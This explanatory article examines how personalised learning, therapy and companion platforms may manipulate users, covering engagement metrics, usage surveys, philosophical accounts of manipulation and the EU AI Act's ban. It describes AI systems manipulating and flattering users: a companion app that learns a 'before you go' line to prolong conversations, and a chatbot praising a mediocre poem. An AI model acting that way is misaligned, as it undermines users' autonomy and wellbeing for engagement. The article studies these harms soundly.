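# Manipulation of emotion and thought by personalised learning and therapy platforms: definitions and evidence

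## How learning and therapy platforms adapt to their users

Personalised learning and therapy platforms are computer programs that use data about each user to change what they show or tell that user. A language app sets harder exercises for someone who has stopped making mistakes. A therapy chatbot brings up a quarrel that a user described last week. People turn to these programs partly because human help is scarce. In *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, Wang, Zhou and Zhou (2025) cite an estimate that 76% to 85% of people with a mental health disorder get no effective treatment.

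Companies can use the same data to keep people on a product for longer than they would choose, or to change how they feel and think by means they would reject if they noticed them. Critics call this manipulation, which roughly means influencing a person by bypassing or weakening their reasoning. Judging this accusation requires some knowledge of what the products can adjust and what their makers gain by adjusting it.

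### Four kinds of product

Adaptive learning apps use a learner's record to choose exercises. Kucirkova's *The promise and pitfalls of personalised learning with new EdTech* gives the example of Duolingo, a language app that provides automatic feedback on learners' progress and assignments fitted to them by the software. *Designing personalised instruction* (Kucirkova, Gerard and Linn, 2021) describes iRead, a reading program that uses each child's performance data to set the order and difficulty of the exercises. The paper reserves the word "adaptation" for this automatic adjustment. It uses "customisation" when a teacher or designer fits material to a whole class, and "individualisation" when the learner's own interests decide the material, as when a volunteer picks a book about spiders for a girl who likes them. An app can also vary things that have little to do with the subject, such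 as badges or the timing and wording of reminders to come back. To tailor reminders, it can use the times at which the learner has opened the app before.

Therapy chatbots deliver or support psychological treatment through conversation. In a scripted chatbot, staff write the lines beforehand and the user's answers determine which line comes next. Woebot, which ran from 2017 to 2025, worked largely this way. Its exercises came from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and test unhelpful thoughts. A scripted chatbot can change the order of exercises or the time of a check-in, but it can only send lines that staff have already written. In a generative chatbot, a language model composes each reply, so the wording, tone and topic can all adapt to what the user has just typed. Wang and colleagues name Well-Mind ChatGPT as an example in their review, which covers 79 studies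 up to September 2024. Twenty of those studies concerned therapeutic tools, and the reviewers found little deployment outside research.

A therapy chatbot gets most of its data on mood from what the user writes. Researchers have also tried phone and wearable sensors that record movement, sleep and social activity, with modest results. Wang and colleagues report a best accuracy of 61.1% for classifying depression in one such study, compared with about 90% in a study that used diary entries. The studies used different people and data, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people reveal a lot about themselves in what they type.

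Companion apps sell an ongoing friendly or romantic relationship with an AI character. A Replika user names a character and may talk with it for months. The program can adjust the character's personality and warmth, what it brings up from earlier conversations, and how often it messages first. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, put the combined users of Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI in the hundreds of millions. Wang and colleagues list Replika among mental health applications because people use it to manage loneliness and anxiety.

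People use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for study and emotional support, among other things. A student may ask the same chatbot about a chemistry problem and, later that evening, tell it about a break-up. The chatbot adapts to the current conversation, to the user's settings and, if the user leaves that function on, to stored notes on earlier conversations. Kirk and colleagues note that major providers now let users choose a warm, friendly tone or a professional one. There is usually no syllabus from a teacher or treatment plan from a clinician, so the user's requests and reactions steer the conversation more than they would in a learning app.

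### Engagement, A/B tests and ratings

Engagement means measured use of a product, such as minutes spent, messages sent, sessions, or days on which a person returns. Companies usually summarise it in a few figures, including daily active users and retention. Daily active users is the number of different people who open the product on a given day. Retention is the share of new users who still return after a fixed time, often a week or a month. Duolingo reports its daily active users to shareholders every quarter. All of these figures can rise whether people learn a great deal or nothing. Education researchers also use "engagement" to mean a pupil's interest and effort, which minutes of use measure poorly, so a claim that an app raises engagement can mean either that pupils use it more or that they are more interested and try harder.

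The standard tool for raising engagement is the A/B test. A company splits users at random into two groups, shows each group a different version of a message or feature, and keeps the version that gets more engagement. Suppose an app sends 100,000 learners a plain reminder that their lesson is ready, and another 100,000 a reproach for letting their study group down. That day, 30.0% of the first group and 30.6% of the second open the app. Between groups of that size, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.2 percentage points, so the 0.6-point gap is very probably a real effect, and the company sends the reproach to everyone. Because it counted only openings, it can't tell whether the extra learners remembered a goal they care about or simply felt guilty. Companies can also let an algorithm choose a version for each person, as Duolingo does with its reminders.

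Chatbot developers also train on ratings. People compare two replies to the same message, or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The developer fits a second model to predict those ratings, then adjusts the chatbot over many rounds so that its replies get higher predicted ratings. Unlike an A/B test, which selects between versions that somebody designed, this training can produce behaviour that nobody designed or foresaw. It also rewards approval, which does not always mean more engagement, since a user may approve of a reply and log off satisfied. Kirk and colleagues see a weakness in the time scale, because developers typically collect approval in brief, isolated exchanges, while people use the product for months.

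### What different payers reward

How hard a company pushes for engagement depends partly on who pays. Advertising gives it the most direct reason to increase time on the product, since each extra session is another chance to show an advertisement. The free version of Duolingo earns money this way. Subscription companies depend on renewals, which usually require regular use but not endless use. Every reply from a language model adds to the company's computing bill, so a subscriber who talks to an AI companion all night for a flat monthly fee may lose it money. A subscription company benefits when customers want to keep access, which creates a conflict of interest in therapy because a client who recovers has a good reason to cancel.

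Under a school contract, someone other than the user chooses the product. A head teacher or school district will want better test scores and less marking, and will probably also check log-ins, since unused licences are hard to justify at renewal. Kucirkova observes that schools find it convenient to let the provider process and interpret pupils' data. The provider then helps to define the figures the school relies on. Health services, insurers and employers that buy therapy software have reason to ask for completed courses of treatment and lower symptom scores, for example on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire. If their contract pays per active user, however, the supplier again measures use.

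Kucirkova argues that commercial logic has already shaped learning apps. She says many of their designers assume that more data is always better and that the best next item resembles the last one. She traces both assumptions to theories of profit and engagement, and objects that lasting learning takes effort, which learners often prefer to avoid. She supports her argument with examples but does not measure one app against another. This does not mean that engagement is bad for learning. After reviewing research from 2000 to 2020, Kucirkova and colleagues treat motivation and engagement as necessary but not sufficient for learning. A company can therefore increase the use of its app whether or not users learn more.

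### How many people use these systems

In spring 2025 Kirk and colleagues questioned 2,028 UK adults who were entering a four-week trial. In the previous twelve months, 33% had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support; 8% did so every week and 4% every day. General-purpose chatbots accounted for 68% of this use and products designed for companionship for 5%. The sample matched the census on age, gender and race, but the participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and had signed up for a study that involved talking to an AI. Heavy AI users were eleven times more likely than others to have sought such contact, so 33% is too high if the sample had a larger share of them than the UK population.

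The Pew Research Center has lower figures for the United States. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, roughly a quarter used them daily, and one in ten used them for emotional support. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) puts use for companionship at 4%. However, Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) reports that 27% of US adult internet users use AI in emotional or social ways. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Someone who complains to ChatGPT about a manager may not call it emotional support, but may well say yes to a broader question.

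Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half, so they are over-represented among those who seek such help from AI. Both figures are shares of AI users, so the shares of the whole population must be smaller.

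Teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork far more than for emotional support. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. They found that 54% had used chatbots for schoolwork, including one in ten who did all or most of their schoolwork with chatbots, while 12% had sought emotional support or advice from them. The question covered chatbots such as ChatGPT and Copilot, so the 54% doesn't measure use of dedicated learning apps. Gotkine (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice*, reported a higher figure for mental health advice, 19.2%, from a study of young Americans that included people aged 18 to 21. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reported a similar share for emotional support among adults under 30.

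Surveys that ask about friendship give more varied results. In Britain, 11% of children aged 8 to 17 told the communications regulator Ofcom that they had used AI as someone to talk to or as a friend, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Gallup polled more than 16,000 young people across the world, and 33% said they had an AI companion, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). The polls covered different ages and countries, and some of Gallup's respondents may have had an ordinary assistant in mind.

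### Telling influence from manipulation

Teachers and therapists also work on people's attention, feelings and self-image, and people pay them to do it, so a platform's doing the same does not by itself show that anything is wrong. A teacher who praises a discouraged pupil is trying to change how the pupil feels about mathematics and about himself. A cognitive behavioural therapist tries to weaken a patient's belief that she is worthless. If a chatbot weakens the same belief, that effect alone does not show whether the patient was treated or manipulated.

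Kucirkova and colleagues report earlier classroom research showing that students improve their written explanations more when they know that the guidance they received responds to their own work. Telling students this when it is true gives them a fact they can use. An app that falsely labelled a stock comment "just for you" might produce some of the same improvement, and its usage records would look the same as those of an app whose comments really were personalised.

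Users' own reports are also an uncertain measure of manipulation. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) found that 22% of American users of language models said they had felt manipulated, and 39% thought they were growing too dependent on the models for answers. Most also reported generally positive experiences. The 22% could be too low, since people may not notice influence that bypasses their reasoning, or too high, since some may call a reply manipulative when they merely disliked it.

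Researchers have therefore studied the question in several ways. Some train a model on user approval and record the resulting behaviour. Others randomly assign people to differently designed chatbots, for a single conversation or for several weeks; only the longer trials can track attachment, recovery or learning. Auditors pose as users of products on the market. Analysts examine records of real use, which show what happened more readily than why. Surveys and interviews add users' own accounts. Case reports can reveal harms too rare for a trial to detect, but they don't show how common those harms are. Much of the best evidence concerns companion apps and general-purpose chatbots, so applying it to other products, such as a reading program for eight-year-olds, requires further argument.

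## How philosophers separate manipulation from persuasion

Many philosophers begin from the rough idea that manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) considers this probably the most popular account of manipulation, but argues that it fits badly. Smiling at a clerk or dressing up for a job interview influences people without giving them a reason, yet hardly anyone calls either manipulative. The account also misses some cases of manipulation. In an example Cohen takes from the philosopher Moti Gorin, a man gives his cousin excellent arguments against the existence of God, knowing that the cousin will kill himself if he loses his faith, and hoping to inherit. The cousin reasons perfectly well throughout, yet the man has plainly manipulated him.

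An app's friendly tone or cheerful colours influence users partly without giving them reasons. If that were enough for manipulation, every product with a personality would count as manipulative, and the word would no longer identify anything objectionable.

### Persuasion, nudging, deception and coercion

Suppose a company wants a lapsed learner to return to her Spanish course, so its app shows her a graph of how many words she has probably forgotten. This is rational persuasion, which *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines as offering reasons that people can think about and evaluate. She may look at the graph and decide that she no longer needs Spanish.

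The company can also put the next lesson at the top of the screen, or switch reminders on by default. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein called such changes nudges, which steer people towards a supposedly better choice without forcing them. Philosophers disagree about whether nudges are manipulative. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) gives the example of a surgeon who tells patients that 90% survive an operation, knowing that fewer would agree if they heard that 10% die. Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to mention one figure first. The entry replies that passengers on a crowded underground train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that this doesn't excuse one who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door. App designers likewise have to put something at the top of the screen, but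 that doesn't settle whether they may choose it to exploit a weakness.

Deception means intentionally causing a false belief, with or without a false statement. Sunstein's *Manipulation* gives the example of an air ticket advertised at "just $199", with $100 of extra fees that the buyer discovers later. The Spanish app could deceive the learner by telling her that her classmates have overtaken her when none of them has. Susser and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation. Cohen disagrees, and describes a grumpy man who tells a passer-by that he doesn't know the way to the market. The man is lying only to end the conversation and has no interest in influencing where the passer-by goes.

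Coercion changes a person's options. A school that fails every pupil who does not log in daily coerces its pupils without tricking them. Some philosophers place manipulation midway between persuasion and coercion on a scale of pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an early example from medical ethics, in which a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to stay on good terms with him, without being convinced. Cohen doubts that pressure is the right measure, because a rich man's offer of a million dollars for your shoes may be harder to resist than a threat to punch you, yet only the threat is coercion.

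### Four test cases

The definitions differ most clearly when applied to particular examples. In the first, a learner misses a day of Spanish, and the next morning her phone shows the app's cartoon fox in tears. She is an adult who knows that the fox is a drawing and that the company wants her back. The company kept the picture because it brought back more learners than a plain reminder in an A/B test.

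The second concerns a woman who is afraid of telephone calls and uses a therapy chatbot. The chatbot has explained that facing a feared situation in small steps usually weakens the fear, and she has agreed to ring a shop and ask when it closes. She keeps putting it off. The chatbot's replies are warm and mention the progress she has made, and she finally makes the call mostly because of that warmth.

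In the third case, a man tells his companion app that he is going to bed. The app replies "before you go, one more thing", but what follows is unimportant, and he stays another twenty minutes. Training for longer conversations produced the line, which nobody at the company wrote.

A general-purpose chatbot calls a competent poem extraordinary, and the poet is delighted. When a friend tells her that the chatbot praises most poems this way, she says she would still rather have the praise.

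### Must manipulation be hidden?

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is covert if the person is not conscious of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. The weaknesses include biases that nearly everyone shares, such as following the crowd, and personal ones, such as a particular fear. Susser and colleagues worry about digital platforms because a company can learn a user's weaknesses from data and adapt the product to those weaknesses in real time. They accept that manipulation can be justified if it brings a large enough benefit.

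On this definition, the crying fox probably does not manipulate an adult, who can see at once what it is for. It might manipulate a six-year-old who thinks the fox is really sad. The farewell line is a better candidate because it looks like an afterthought but serves to keep the user there. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes something similar at Uber. When drivers tried to log out, the app might tell them that they were $10 away from making $330. A driver can read that message without noticing that the target is arbitrary, or that an unmet target tends to keep people working.

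A guilt trip is hard to miss, but most people still call it manipulative. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk takes an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels the trip. She may see exactly what he is doing. Klenk adds the example of a woman approaching her thirtieth birthday who sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why the advertisers have picked her, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

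Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the influencer usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. Once people know that someone is trying to influence them, they can take it into account like any other fact. The attempt was manipulative but failed to manipulate them. Other philosophers hold that it is the motive that must be hidden, so the target may notice the pressure as long as she misreads its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia's counterexample is a teenager nagging for a new phone, whose motive is obvious to any parent.

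Klenk also has an argument against requiring manipulation to be hidden that does not depend on intuitions about examples. Under that requirement, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride manipulates her only if she isn't alert enough to notice, and she can then seem partly to blame. The definition would also encourage governments to teach users to spot tricks rather than stop companies from using them.

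The strength of the reply depends partly on the empirical question of whether people can discount an influence once they notice it. Someone can know that a company drew a cartoon to make her feel guilty and still feel guilty. If disclosure removes most of the effect, Susser and colleagues are right to put so much weight on hiddenness. Otherwise, a company could disclose in its settings menu that it uses guilt to influence users and still keep most of the effect.

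### Leading people into error

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulation by the direction in which the influencer tries to move the target, whether or not the influence is hidden. He compares belief, desire and emotion to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Manipulating someone means trying to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that she may lose her job so that anxiety will make her easier to bully. He manipulates her without saying anything false, by making her focus on something irrelevant to the decision.

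Noggle judges whether influence is manipulative by the influencer's ideals. Just as a person who says something false but believes it is not lying, a person who stirs up an emotion he sincerely thinks is fitting is not manipulating, even if he is wrong. Noggle therefore accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not a manipulator, though he may be something worse.

On Noggle's account, the therapy chatbot is clearly not manipulating the patient, because she already believes that she has good reason to ring the shop and the chatbot's warmth brings her desire into line with that belief. He holds that a psychologist who uses conditioning for this purpose is doing therapy, a case of what he calls "non-rational counselling". The flattery is manipulative if the people responsible for it think the poem is merely competent, because they are trying to give the poet a false belief, even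 if she enjoys the praise.

The crying fox is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether the designers think users should feel guilty about missing a day. A team that only compared return rates may never have considered this. Noggle's definition requires an intention to lead someone astray, so designers can avoid the charge of manipulation by not considering whether the guilt is deserved.

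Cohen considers this perhaps the most compelling account in the literature, but argues that people can manipulate without leading anyone astray. He imagines a beggar who follows a family until they are in an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for money in front of his children. In Cohen's view, the beggar manipulates the father even though the father believes in giving and his feelings are appropriate to the situation.

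Cohen also thinks a method can be manipulative even when its result is good. In Freud's psychoanalysis, the therapist encourages a patient to transfer feelings she once had for a parent onto him, and uses those feelings to uncover what she is hiding. Cohen thinks this is plainly manipulation as well as therapy, even if it helps her. The warm chatbot may be manipulative too, especially if the patient rings the shop mainly to please it.

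Noggle's 2025 book *Manipulation* restates his view in terms of mistakes: manipulation introduces a mistake into the target's mental states or processes. Including processes helps the view account for open pressure such as nagging, because people who give in may believe nothing false but still act against their own judgement of what is best. The man who stays up with his companion app after deciding to sleep may be making a mistake of this kind. Cohen replies with an example in which two parents are arguing about a camping trip and one calls out to the children to ask who wants to go. The children cheer, and the other parent correctly judges that going is now better than disappointing them. That parent has given in to manipulation without making any mistake. The dispute continues, and De Marco and Davies's *Manipulation* introduces a debate between Noggle and Cohen scheduled for September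 2026, with comments from four other philosophers due in March 2027.

### Influence that ignores people's reasons

Klenk's own definition fits the team that only compared return rates. He proposes that manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and choose a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons she may have for doing so. This careless influence, as he calls it, can be open or hidden, and it need not lead to error. The manipulator may even care about the target's interests. For example, a parent who turns putting on shoes into a race knows that there are good reasons to wear shoes but doesn't bother to show them to the child. Klenk would count this as manipulation and suspects that it is often permissible, since his definition does not assume that manipulation is wrong.

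The crying fox is manipulative on this account, because an A/B test that counts only openings ignores whether users see their reasons. Whether the therapy chatbot is manipulative depends on why its makers chose a warm tone. If they chose it because patients who feel safe take in the explanation better, they care whether the patient sees her reasons. If they chose it only because it raised completion rates, they are careless, however much the exercise helps her.

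The drawback of this definition is its breadth. Cohen, criticising a related proposal by Gorin, observes that a friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder does not reveal reasons either. Under a definition this broad, showing that an app manipulates people does not settle whether the manipulation is objectionable.

Sunstein also keeps the definition separate from the moral verdict. He argues that a doctor might manipulate a patient to protect her health, and that the act might be good. His 2025 book offers two accounts of manipulation, which he does not expect to cover every case. One of its opening puzzles involves a platform whose AI learns what each user will click on, in order to maximise engagement, until some users seem to become addicted. The formula that Klenk and Cohen discuss comes from Sunstein's 2016 work. Under that formula, influence on people's choices is manipulative to the extent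 that it does too little to engage their ability to reflect and deliberate.

This makes manipulation a matter of degree. The fox gives the learner little to think about, but she has all day to consider it. The farewell line appears just as the man is leaving and delays him before he has considered whether to stay. The formula covers flattery only when it affects a choice, such as whether the poet gives up her job to write.

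Sunstein counts influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Klenk objects that plenty of innocent influence never aims at reflection. Cohen objects to the word "sufficiently", because how much reflection is enough depends on custom, and people expect different things from a salesman than from a spouse.

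### Whether any definition will do

Cohen concludes that people must already be able to recognise manipulation before they can apply any of these definitions correctly. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning that people apply the word based on several typical features, no fixed set of which is required. One typical feature is that the manipulator uses an understanding of someone's mind to control her and give her a part in his scheme. The other features depend largely on the relationship between the two people, so "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you" can be a fair warning, emotional pressure or a threat.

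On this approach, the farewell line looks manipulative because it exploits what makes people stay, while the fox looks closer to ordinary advertising. Cohen discusses a case similar to the flattery, in which someone who needs a colleague's help praises her at every opportunity, always for things he truly admires. Cohen calls this manipulation without deception. So even deserved praise for the poem could be manipulative if its purpose was to keep the poet subscribed. But the approach is hard to apply to software because it relies on a shared feel for what is normal, and people have had only a few years to develop one for flattery from software, compared with thousands for flattery between friends.

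Other philosophers are untroubled by the lack of a definition. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, borrow a comparison with geologists, who study mountains without agreeing exactly where a hill becomes a mountain. In their introduction to the same volume, *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, they report Barnhill's advice to find out what worries people when they call something manipulative, and then ask whether the worry is justified. Legislators have adopted working definitions without waiting for agreement, as have researchers at Google DeepMind who wanted to measure manipulation.

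None of the philosophers says whether these four products are manipulative, but applying their definitions gives fairly clear results. The table has no column for Cohen because he offers no rule to apply.

| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Careless influence | Too little reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crying mascot | No, for an adult who sees its purpose | Only if the designers think the guilt undeserved | Yes | Slightly |
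| Warm therapy chatbot | No, if the patient knows the method | No | Only if the makers chose warmth for completion rates alone | Hardly |
| "Before you go, one more thing" | Yes, if someone intended it | Yes, if someone intended it | Yes, if the company counts as its author | Yes |
| Flattery the user enjoys | Yes, if intended, until she learns of it | Yes, if the makers think it undeserved | Yes, if the makers care only about ratings | Only where it affects a choice |

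Philosophers come closest to agreement on the farewell line. Most would call it manipulative, but only if somebody meant it to work that way, and in the example nobody did.

### When nobody intended the influence

In ordinary usage, manipulation seems to require intent. Jongepier and Klenk cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who points out that it would be odd to apologise for manipulating someone by explaining that you hadn't realised you were doing it. An AI companion trained on engagement has no obvious intent to manipulate. Training made replies such as "before you go" more likely because longer conversations followed them.

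One response is to look for the people behind the system. Someone at the company decided to reward long conversations, and on Klenk's definition, not caring how the system would prolong them may be enough to count as manipulation. But responsibility can spread across many people, none of whom wanted users to lose sleep. Jongepier and Klenk summarise a chapter in which Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt argue that manipulation through engagement maximisation is an emergent phenomenon, more like collective action than one person's plan. In another chapter, Pepp and colleagues suggest that people might speak as if machines manipulate, even if machines do not literally do so.

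*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) separates four properties that researchers can investigate one at a time: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It does not claim that manipulation requires all four.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for such an incentive by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from the system's actions, through their effects, to its reward. For the companion, arrows run from the farewell line to the man's curiosity, from his curiosity to further messages, and from those messages to the reward. Because this path passes through his state of mind, training can favour replies that change it. However, it is often hard to know which arrows to draw. A model can also learn manipulative lines by imitating text from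 the internet rather than from the reward. And a system may never act on an incentive, for example because it had too little training to discover which actions increase the reward.

Carroll and colleagues use "intent" in a sense that implies nothing about consciousness. A system intends an effect if it makes sense to understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. This distinguishes a regular strategy from an accident. One test is to change what the behaviour achieves and see whether the behaviour changes too. For example, developers could retrain the companion in a simulated world where farewell lines no longer keep anyone talking. If the lines disappear, they were there for their effect, but if they remain, the model may have copied them from people who drag out their goodbyes. Another test, modelled on criminal law, is whether the system had alternatives,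 could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. Foresight is the hardest of these to establish because a language model's picture of the world is hidden in its internal workings.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Researchers can ask users about this, but users are often wrong about how a system works, and they are likely to say yes to a leading question such as "did the app try to make you stay?" A less direct measure is how well people can predict what the system will do. For example, users could read a conversation up to the point where the user says goodbye, then guess the system's reply. Those who expect it to try to keep the user talking know the pattern, though they may not know why it works on them.

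To establish harm, researchers have to compare how someone fares with how she would have fared without the influence. Comparing her with how she was at the start is a poor substitute, because people change anyway, often for the better. Carroll and colleagues describe attempts to estimate how people would have changed by themselves. A randomised trial can make the comparison more directly by giving some users a version of the companion without farewell lines. But a trial cannot settle whether a better mood makes up for being steered, since one can argue that even beneficial manipulation is harmful when it overrides a person's own deliberation.

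The four properties need separate evidence. If people stay longer after a farewell line, the line works, and a system rewarded for engagement has an incentive to use it. Longer stays do not show that users were unaware of the line's effect or worse off because of it. Carroll and colleagues also insist that attributing intent to a system does not relieve its designers of responsibility for making it safe.

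### Consent to treatment and teaching

People ask therapists and teachers for influence that goes beyond argument, and they sometimes use it on themselves. Cohen mentions setting an alarm clock ten minutes fast to create a false sense of urgency. A learner who switches on the crying fox because she knows guilt gets her to practise does much the same with a company's help.

The effect of her consent depends on the definition of manipulation. For Susser and colleagues, informed consent tends to remove the manipulation, because the influence is no longer hidden. On Klenk's account, the fox may still be manipulative, but her consent helps make it acceptable. This position is coherent if manipulation is often, but not inherently, morally bad, as Cohen (2025) argues in the book as a whole.

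Teaching needs some freedom to simplify. Cohen quotes the medieval philosopher Maimonides, who held that a teacher must sometimes give a somewhat inaccurate account of a hard subject so that pupils can first grasp an easier one. A physics app that draws electrons circling the nucleus like planets deliberately gives pupils a false picture as a step towards a better one. Pupils can't approve each simplification in advance, because they would already need to know the physics. Instead, they or their parents agree to a process aimed at understanding. A patient can likewise agree to encouragement without vetting every sentence.

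Such consent covers only what serves the agreed aim. The woman who fears telephones agreed to warmth that would help her make calls, not to warmth meant to get her to renew her subscription, even though the words might be identical. If the company tests how the chatbot's tone affects subscriber retention, the same warmth can come to serve both purposes, and neither she nor a clinician may be able to tell which one a given reply serves.

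To consent, a user also has to know roughly what the method is. Carroll and colleagues note that people cannot consent to an influence they are unaware of. Agreement in general terms can partly meet this requirement, as when a patient enters psychoanalysis knowing that strong feelings about the therapist are part of it. But if a company retrains a chatbot in June, the box a user ticked in January to accept the terms is weak evidence that she agreed to the chatbot's new manner.

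Young children can't give this kind of consent. Klenk suspects that parents often do nothing wrong when they influence small children without showing them reasons, partly because the children can't yet grasp the reasons. Parents may do this because they are responsible for the child. A parent or school can accept a reading program's methods on a child's behalf if the methods help the child learn to read. It is much harder to see how they could accept a program that makes the child feel guilty to raise the company's number of daily users.

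Medical ethics adds a condition about consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, though they agree far less about which influences are manipulative. If consent includes the freedom to stop, the condition covers the choice to stay as well as the choice to start. A therapist may give a patient reasons not to quit after three sessions, but the farewell line acts on the decision to leave without giving any. Even if the man once asked for a companion that would keep him talking, he withdraws that request for the evening when he says goodnight. His earlier consent can hardly justify a message that works by stopping him from withdrawing it.

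The flattered poet is a harder case, because she endorses the influence after learning about it. If she wants the pleasure of praise and does not care whether it is accurate, she loses little. But if she then sends the poem to forty magazines because she believes the praise, she is relying on the accuracy she said she didn't need. The timing of her friend's question also matters, because after months of compliments she may well think highly of the chatbot, and her approval may be partly an effect of the flattery.

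## What the law counts as manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The article doesn't define most of its key terms. The main guide to their meaning is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). *Prohibited practices*, published by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes these guidelines as non-binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

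### Manipulative and deceptive techniques

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if an AI system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour. That means appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided. The decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

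Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, as when a video includes an image too brief to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. For example, a chatbot might imitate a relative's voice to get money. The European Commission generally doesn't treat a chatbot's accidental errors as deception if its maker has warned users and built in safeguards, but this exception doesn't cover systems used in sensitive areas such as health and education.

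Purposefully manipulative techniques are harder to define. The Commission describes them as designed, or objectively aiming, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. *Recital 29*, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the Act's articles and is available on the European Commission's website, includes techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. An open guilt trip can therefore qualify, so the law is closer to Klenk than to Susser and colleagues on this point.

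The Commission thinks an AI system can meet the "purposefully" condition without any human intending it, although the word suggests that somebody must have had a purpose. Citing Carroll and colleagues, it gives the example of a system that picks up manipulative techniques from its training data, and it adds that a system can also learn them because they get better human feedback. So the companion app's "before you go, one more thing" could count even though nobody wrote it. There is an exception for "merely incidental" behaviour if the provider has taken suitable precautions, but a company that rewarded long conversations in training would struggle to argue that the line was incidental. A court might still take "purposefully" more literally than the Commission does.

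The ban can apply to a technique that has the effect of distorting people's behaviour, so authorities don't have to prove that the company intended this. In one of the Commission's examples, a wellbeing chatbot meant to encourage healthy habits leads some users to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban applies if this is reasonably likely to cause serious illness and the maker has taken no precautions. Authorities still need a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm.

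The test for material distortion comes from consumer law. Authorities ask whether the technique would substantially impair the choices of an average member of the group it affects. Where manipulation is highly personalised, the Commission lets them consider a specific individual instead. This matters for chatbots that remember their users, since a message that most people would ignore may work on someone who has told the chatbot her fears.

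Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. *Recital 29* includes harm that accumulates over time, which might include losing an hour of sleep every night to a companion app.

Two companion apps in the guidelines show why this condition matters. One uses human-like features and emotional cues that make users dependent on it, with a risk of suicidal behaviour, and the Commission gives it as an example of psychological harm. The other is also human-like and uses technology that responds to emotion to make users more engaged, but it is outside the ban because it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The two designs might differ little, so a company may need evidence about its users' lives, as well as its design documents, to know whether its product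 is legal.

### Exploiting vulnerable users

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Again, the system must materially distort behaviour and be likely to cause significant harm, but authorities do not have to show that it appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission reasons that these users are already less able to protect themselves. Its examples include a game that studies each child's behaviour and uses unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play, which harms the child's sleep and schoolwork. Another is a therapeutic chatbot that exploits users' mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. The ban does not affect learning apps in general.

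Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under this provision. The Commission argues that loneliness is not a specific social or economic situation because anyone can be lonely, so only the general ban on manipulative techniques covers its exploitation. Many adult users of companion apps therefore lack the extra protection. That protection may cover someone with a long-term mental illness, as a person with a disability, but probably not someone who is miserable after a divorce.

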